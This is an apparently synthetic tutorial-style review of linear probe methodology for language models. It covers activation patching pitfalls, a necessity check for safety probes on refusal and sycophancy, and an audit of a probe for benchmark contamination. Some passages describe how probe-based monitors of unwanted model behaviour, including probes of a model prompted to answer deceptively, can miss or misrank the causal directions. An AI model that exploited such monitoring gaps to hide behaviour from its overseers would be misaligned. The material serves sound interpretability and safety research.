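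A patch carries over everything that differs between the inputs, so A and B should differ only in the property. Patching at a late layer is a weak test, because nearly everything that determines the answer has to pass through the activation by then. *Refit the Probe* patched layer 22 of a 24-layer Mamba model and transferred 97.5% of the difference on parity, though none of its single-direction removals at that layer had a clear effect.

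To test one direction, a researcher can patch only the component along w:

h′ = h_A + (w·h_B − w·h_A)w.

Patching a single direction w replaces input A's component along w with input B's. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can change the output even when the difference between the two inputs' activations has no effect on it. Suppose unit 1 is −1 for A and +1 for B, but no later layer reads it. Unit 2 affects the output but is 0 for both inputs. If w = (0.71, 0.71), the patch changes A's activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Unit 2 is now active, so the output changes and w appears to carry the property. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. A researcher who patches a single direction should therefore check that patching the whole activation has at least as large an effect.

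### A necessity check for safety probes

Some developers want to use linear probes to monitor models for unwanted behaviour and to suppress it. A 2026 LessWrong post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, argues that researchers usually validate such probes by detecting and steering the behaviour, and that they should also test whether removing the direction reduces it. The author tried all three on refusal and sycophancy in four families of language models. Steering worked for every probe. The post gives AUROCs of at least 0.91 for detection, although its table lists one probe at 0.49. Removal gave mixed results:

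| Model and behaviour | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Wrong sign (+3 points) | Worked |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The author's explanation is the one in the sentiment and formality example. If a nuisance variable such as formality or length differs between the classes, the mean difference points partly towards it, and removing that direction may leave the causal one mostly intact. The proposed check is:

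1. Calculate the difference between the class means.
2. Remove the direction in which activations vary most within the classes, rescale the rest, and calculate the mean difference again.
3. If the cosine between the two directions is at least 0.80, keep the original. Otherwise use the corrected one.
4. Remove the chosen direction at every token and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the change in how often the behaviour occurs.
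5. If the interval excludes zero in the expected direction, accept the direction as causal. Otherwise raise an alarm.

Across 22 cases, the check found 17 causal directions and raised 5 alarms. In Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54, and switching to the corrected direction changed a 3-point increase into a 17-point decrease.

The post reports that the check found every causal direction and raised no false alarms. This is less impressive than it sounds, because removal is also the test of whether a direction counts as causal. The author chose the threshold of 0.80 using the same cases, though any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have given the same choices. The 22 cases also come from only four model families and two behaviours, so they are not independent.

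The check may raise an alarm only because there were too few prompts. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts normally and 40 of 100 after the removal, the interval for the change runs from about −24 to +4 points. That interval includes zero, so the check raises an alarm even though refusals fell by 10 points.

The check doesn't train a new probe after removing the direction, so it can't show that the information is gone. In Gemma-2, the corrected direction has a cosine of 0.54 with the difference between the class means, so removing it leaves about 84% of the distance between the means, assuming both directions are expressed in the original coordinates. The 17-point drop is evidence that the direction affects refusal, but a new probe could probably still detect refusal after the removal. The check also doesn't compare this result with the effect of removing random directions.

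*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) is the closest work to an independent replication. Aamir and Bin Adil asked a similar question about a form of sycophancy in which a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, but they did not test the post's protocol. They wrote down their hypotheses in advance and tested eight models on 568 trivia questions, using four kinds of objection with five wordings each.

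For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, they subtracted the mean activation for holding firm from the mean for giving in, then averaged these differences. Like matched pairs of texts, this comparison within questions controls for difficulty. They accepted a direction as usable if its AUROC on held-out questions was at least 0.70 and clearly above the score for shuffled labels. None of the models with 3 billion parameters or fewer met this standard. They then removed the direction at every layer in three models, using held-out questions:

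| Model | AUROC | Change in wrong reversals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Below 0.70 | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the removal prevented about a quarter of the reversals. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts whether the probe's direction matters causally. Three models are too few to establish this. The effects in the two Qwen models differ by only about one standard error, so the smaller model may have a similar effect that went undetected. The contrast with Llama is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors. But Aamir and Bin Adil removed only one direction, so Llama may still use the same information along other directions.

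Two of their precautions are worth copying. They used the same software to generate the answers with and without the removal, because two programs running the same model often produced different text. They also used 32-bit numbers, after finding that 16-bit formats changed about one outcome in ten, which was more than the effect they were measuring.

### Decodable information that does not drive the output

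Several recent studies report that a probe can read information that doesn't appear to reach the output in the expected way. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a linear probe could read from a model's activations which of two events causes the other, but the model's yes-or-no answers failed to express it. The activations and the answer came from the same run of the model, so a difference in the prompt can't explain the gap.

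*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that stop refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless data. The signal for refusal still rises through the middle and later layers, but a signal for compliance rises earlier and higher. Patching the final layer from the retrained model into the original model made the original stop refusing. This confirms that the change has taken effect by the final layer but doesn't show where it begins.

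Failed steering is weaker evidence that information is unused. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could detect when a model was about to state a falsehood, but steering along the probes' directions corrected 0% of the errors in models of several architectures and sizes. The study concludes that the probes detect a correlate of the error, not its cause. But correcting a false statement requires knowing the true one, and a direction that separates true statements from false ones doesn't supply it. The model might use the direction for something else, such as controlling whether it expresses doubt.

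Sometimes a network uses the information in the opposite way to the one researchers suspected. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a small language model at a stage of training when its accuracy on a forced choice was below chance. A probe direction distinguished prompts with a repeated mention from those without one, and it seemed a likely cause of the errors. But subtracting the direction once lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0%, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%. The first drop was only 8 of the 300 prompts, but accuracy fell further with every increase in the amount subtracted, and control directions did not have the same effect.

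### Used information that probes rank low

A component can also matter more to the network's output than its probe score suggests. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) ranked a model's attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer, by how well a probe on each head could detect insecure code, then disabled the 256 highest-ranked heads one at a time. For every type of vulnerability, the correlation between a head's probe rank and its effect on the output was close to zero (−0.07 to 0.02). The head with the largest effect ranked between 64th and 249th, depending on the type. Testing only high-scoring heads tends to lower the correlation, but an analyst who examined just the top few would still have missed the head with the largest effect.

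Probe accuracy can also misrank layers by how much the model depends on the probed direction. In *Refit the Probe*, a 24-layer Mamba model tracked bracket depth, and probe accuracy peaked at 99.0% in the last layer. Removing the probe's direction there lowered the model's score by 0.7 points, while removing the corresponding direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46 points, the largest drop at any layer. Testing only the last layer would have missed most of this dependence.

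Tiwari and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch inside a single probe. They prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and probed it for the truth of factual statements. With a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction and the features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that were only on the probe's list and 1% for random features.

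The gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The random features were also a weak control. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive for any given input, so removing random ones hardly changes the activation.

Tiwari and colleagues also chose features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, taking account of how active each one was, and removing 16 of these changed 17.6% of the answers. Most of what the probe's weights missed was therefore how active the features were, which an analyst can measure without intervening on the model. Almost all the changes were in one direction. In one test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and 4 from "false" to "true". The model's accuracy did not improve, so the features affected which answer it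 gave without making it more honest.

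## A complete audit of one probe result

A language model trained on a benchmark's questions may score well by remembering them. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for the questions. In *Excess Separability* (August 2026), Florian Braun tests whether a linear probe can detect this contamination from a model's activations. Some of the tests use models that other researchers had contaminated on purpose, so the result the probe should give is known.

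### The original result

Braun set out to correct a probe from *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Liu, Zhu and colleagues collected texts that a model had not seen, trained a copy of the model on half of them, and fitted a probe on the copy's activations to tell the two halves apart. They then applied the probe to the original model. On WikiMIA, a set of short Wikipedia passages, the probe distinguished passages Pythia-2.8B had seen from those it had not with an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.655 for the best method without a probe.

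The seen passages in WikiMIA come from pages about events before 2017, and the unseen ones from pages about events after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a classifier on the words of each passage without using a language model. With the threshold set to misclassify 5% of the unseen passages, it identified 94.7% of the seen ones. The best published method that used a model identified 43.2%, and checking whether all the dates in a passage fell before 2023 identified 52.3%. According to *SoK* (2024), the most predictive words in WikiMIA are mostly years. A probe could therefore reach 0.698 by detecting dates and topics, without detecting any trace of training.

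Liu and colleagues also tried contaminated models from *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023). The AUROC was 0.540 for a benchmark that appeared once in the training data and 0.519 for one that appeared twice. With about 800 test questions per class, the standard error is roughly 0.014, so 0.540 is nearly three standard errors above chance. But another method they tested scored 0.461 on the same questions, about as far below chance. A score that far below chance suggests that the two classes of questions differed in some way unrelated to training.

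### The item sets, models and reading position

Braun requires two sets of texts that nobody could tell apart better than chance from the text alone. The study compares three sources, using a classifier without access to the tested model to check this requirement:

| Source | Seen and unseen texts | Models | Accuracy without the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Older and newer Wikipedia passages | Pythia-160M and 410M | 85.5–85.6% |
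| The Pile, Pythia's training corpus | Training and validation texts | Pythia-160M and 410M | 49.0–52.1% |
| PIQA, questions about everyday physical tasks | Injected and withheld questions | Two contaminated models with 1.4 billion parameters | 50.8–51.5% |

PIQA is the strongest of the three designs because the questions added to the training data were chosen at random, so they differ from the withheld questions only by chance. Oren and colleagues added 1,000 questions from the PIQA test file, 7 times for one model and 50 times for the other. Braun recovered the withheld questions by comparing the added ones with the full file.

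The probe reads the last token before the answer. Training on a question can make a model better at answering it, so a probe that read the answer might detect only that the question was easy for the model. Liu and colleagues took this risk by putting the whole text in the prompt and then asking whether it was correct. On PIQA, Braun ran the probe once on the question alone (about 7 words) and once on the full record (about 44 words).

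### The excess and its controls

Braun's classifier for surface differences combines four kinds of features:

- the average of the prefix's token embeddings, before any processing by the network
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple measurements, such as length, word length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that another language model, trained on none of the texts, gives to the tokens

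The excess separability at layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = BA_ℓ − BA_nuis,

where BA_ℓ is the probe's balanced accuracy at that layer and BA_nuis is the balanced accuracy of the surface classifier, using the same type of probe and the same data splits. For example, 60% from the activations and 52% from surface features give an excess of 8 points.

The protocol also includes a randomised-label control. The analyst gives every text a random label, repeats the analysis and subtracts the result from the excess to get a version of selectivity. Because each question occurs only once, this control can detect leakage between training and test data but can't measure how much the probe learns by itself. Braun requires the control but reports no results for it on real models.

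In simulations, the excess turned out to be unusable as a test. Braun generated activations with 96 dimensions that contained a surface difference but no trace of training, then increased the number of surface features:

| Surface features | Surface classifier's accuracy | False positives (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

With more features, the surface classifier had more weights to estimate from the same data, so its accuracy fell. The activation probe's accuracy did not fall, so the excess grew. The more thorough list of surface features therefore made contamination appear where there was none.

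### Testing the shape across layers

For the real models, Braun tested how accuracy changes with depth, using

T = Σ w_ℓ (BA_ℓ − B_ℓ),

where the weights w_ℓ sum to zero and B_ℓ is a baseline for each layer. Because of the zero sum, subtracting BA_nuis from every layer changes nothing. With weights of −1, 0 and 1 and accuracies of 52%, 54% and 57%, the contrast is 5 points both before and after subtracting 50 from each. The surface classifier is then only a check on whether the two sets are comparable.

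To get the baseline, Braun split a separate group of unseen texts by a surface feature, so that the two parts were about as easy to distinguish at the embedding layer as the real sets. Since the model had seen none of these texts, any change in accuracy with depth should come from surface differences. The baseline varied by 12.6 to 29.1 points across layers on WikiMIA and by 2.7 to 3.9 points on the Pile.

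Braun reports a correlation of 0.87 across six audits between this variation and the surface classifier's accuracy, and concludes that the correction is largest where it is most needed. But the correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between WikiMIA and the Pile. Among the four Pile audits, the baseline varied less where the surface classifier was more accurate.

On WikiMIA, T was +0.036 for the smaller model and +0.046 for the larger one. Braun issued no verdict because surface features alone distinguish the two sets. On the Pile, all four values of T were negative, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00. Braun takes this as a sign that the test behaves properly on well-matched sets. But if there is no effect, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even if we count only one result from each of the two Pile sources, both p-values would be 0.94 or higher only about 0.4% of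 the time. The correction may therefore push T too low, which would hide a weak trace of training.

### The results on PIQA

Braun used ridge regression for the probe because its predictions are a linear function of the labels. Each shuffle in the permutation test therefore needs only one matrix multiplication per layer instead of retraining. In a timing test, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with an estimated 1.9 hours with retraining.

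The permutation test treated the baseline as exact, but the baseline came from one random split of the unseen texts. Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds and found that the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation results. The last column below includes this extra uncertainty.

| Copies in training | Text read | T | Original p-value | Corrected p-value |
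|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Question only | −0.0046 | 0.909 | 0.803 |
| 7 | Full record | +0.0108 | 0.0075 | 0.0745 |
| 50 | Question only | +0.0049 | 0.080 | 0.221 |
| 50 | Full record | +0.0035 | 0.210 | 0.312 |

For the 7-copy model reading the full record, the total standard deviation is √(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65 times the original. A result that was 2.4 of the original standard deviations above zero is therefore only 1.5 of the new ones above zero. If there were no effect in any of four independent tests, the smallest p-value would be 0.0745 or lower 27% of the time.

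Braun also distrusts this result because T was higher with 7 copies than with 50, although more copies should leave a stronger trace. That is weak evidence by itself, because the difference of 0.0073 could easily be chance. Each value has a standard error of about 0.007, including the baseline's uncertainty.

### What the subtraction assumes

The same internal signal produces a smaller excess when the surface features are already informative, because accuracies don't add. Suppose the activations contain all the surface information plus an independent trace of training with a d′ of 1. If the surface features are useless, the trace raises accuracy from 50% to 69%, an excess of 19 points. On WikiMIA, the surface classifier's 85.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.1. Adding the trace raises d′ to √(2.1² + 1²), or about 2.3, and accuracy to 88%, an excess of only 2.4 points.

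The excess can even be negative. If the activations contain only the trace and none of the surface information, the probe scores 69% and the excess is −16 points. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by giving one probe both the baseline features and the activations and another the baseline features alone. The difference between their scores, +2.4 points in this example, measures what the activations add.

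They measured this gain in bits and applied it to parts of speech in ELMo, with the fixed word vectors as the baseline. Ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent gap between the layers. For contamination, the analyst could give the second probe a single number for each text, the surface classifier's held-out score, so that thousands of character features would not overwhelm the activations. Accuracy is still a poor unit for comparing sources, since the same trace adds 19 points in one and 2.4 in another, so the analyst should also report the gain in bits.

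Neither method accounts for a surface difference that nobody measured. If the surface classifier scores 50% but misses a difference with a d′ of 0.5, the probe can reach 60%, 10 points above the classifier, without detecting any trace of training. Such differences are hard to anticipate. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain terms such as "GPT-4", a model released that March. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between seen and unseen items in most of the recent benchmarks it tested. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that evaluating a detector of training data requires unseen items from the same distribution as the seen ones.

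For PIQA, random assignment provides those items and also makes the baseline unnecessary. The analyst could choose a layer in advance and compare the probe's accuracy directly with the accuracies from shuffled labels. This would avoid the noise from the baseline, which was larger than the noise from the permutation test.

### What the null result means

The null result on PIQA does not mean that the models were never trained on the questions. Oren and colleagues compared the probability that the 50-copy model gave to the questions in their original order with the probabilities it gave to shuffled orders. The probability was higher for the original order, by enough that the computed p-value was numerically zero. The model had retained something about the file that Braun's test did not detect.

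One reason may be a lack of power. The true T would have to be about 0.014 to 0.018, larger than any of the four observed values, for the test to reach significance 80% of the time with the corrected p-values. The test is also insensitive to some kinds of trace. If the weights rise in equal steps over the 49 layers, a trace that adds 5 points at every layer after the embedding raises T only 12% as much as one that grows steadily to 5 points at the last layer.

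The probe may also have had too little data to find a weak trace. Suppose the activations have 1,600 dimensions with equal, independent noise, and a perfect probe could reach 60% accuracy. A probe that uses the difference between the class means, estimated from 800 questions per class, would score only about 52%.

Braun planned an experiment that would train models on 0 to 32 copies of a benchmark and measure how T grows, but had not run it. Without its results, nobody can convert T into a number of copies. At most, the PIQA results show that this test did not detect a linearly readable trace of training that grows with depth. They cover only the last token of the text in two models, one trained on the questions 7 times and the other 50 times.

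### Checks still to run

Braun standardizes each coordinate of the activations but does not test whether their norm differs between seen and unseen questions. An analyst could add a norm-only classifier and a probe on unit-length activations at each layer. On PIQA, an above-chance score from the norm-only classifier would still be evidence of training, because the questions were assigned at random, and it would show that the trace is at least partly a difference in norm. On WikiMIA, the same score could come from differences in date or topic.

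A transfer test would show whether the probe detects exposure in general. The 50-copy model also trained on samples from nine other test sets, so the analyst could train the probe on injected and withheld PIQA questions and test it on injected and withheld questions from one of the others. The analyst could also run the PIQA questions through a model that never trained on them. If a probe separates the injected questions from the withheld ones there too, the difference must come from the questions.

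The study includes no intervention, and until a probe finds a reliable direction there is nothing to intervene on. If a larger experiment found one, the analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Measure how much more probable the model finds the injected questions than the withheld ones. If there is no gap, choose another behaviour that exposure has changed.
2. Find the probe's directions using half of the questions.
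3. Remove them at every layer while the model reads the other half, and check the erasure with a new probe.
4. Measure the gap again, and compare the change with the effect of removing random directions of matched variance.

A smaller gap would support the claim that the model uses the trace when it predicts the text. To claim that the trace also raises benchmark scores, the analyst would have to measure the change in accuracy on injected and withheld questions, since a model can memorize a question without answering it more accurately.

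### A table for any probe result

The forum post *probing is not enough* proposes a similar audit for safety probes, which rates the evidence as "insufficient evidence" when nobody has run an intervention. A probe without an intervention can still support narrower claims, so the table gives a permitted sentence for each check. Not every check applies to every study, and a sentence is permitted only if the result has also passed the applicable checks above it.

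| Check | Rival explanation | Result that counts against the claim | Strongest permitted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-wise split and permutation test | Leakage, luck or choosing the best layer | Shuffled labels often score as high as the real ones | "A linear probe can predict the label on new examples from this layer and position." |
| Control task with repeated items | The probe memorized a label for each item | Control accuracy is close to real accuracy | "Memorized labels do not explain the accuracy." |
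| Raw input and untrained network | The input or architecture already made the property readable | Either baseline matches the trained network | "Training made the property easier to read linearly than in these baselines." |
| Nuisance-only classifier | Measured surface differences | Activations add nothing to the nuisance variables | "The activations predict the label beyond the nuisance variables we measured." |
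| Matched pairs, random assignment or transfer to a new source | Unmeasured differences between the classes | Accuracy falls to chance | "The result holds when we remove or change the differences covered by this design." |
| Norm-only classifier and unit-length activations | A difference in activation size | Accuracy falls to chance at unit length | "The classes differ in the direction of their activations as well as any difference in size." |
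| Transfer between conditions, with the allowed gain fitted | The second condition only changed the gain | The transferred probe reaches the ceiling | "This kind of gain does not explain the difference between conditions." |
| Linear erasure, a new probe and matched random directions | The network does not use the information | Erasure changes the output no more than random removal does | "The network's output depends on something in the subspace we removed." |
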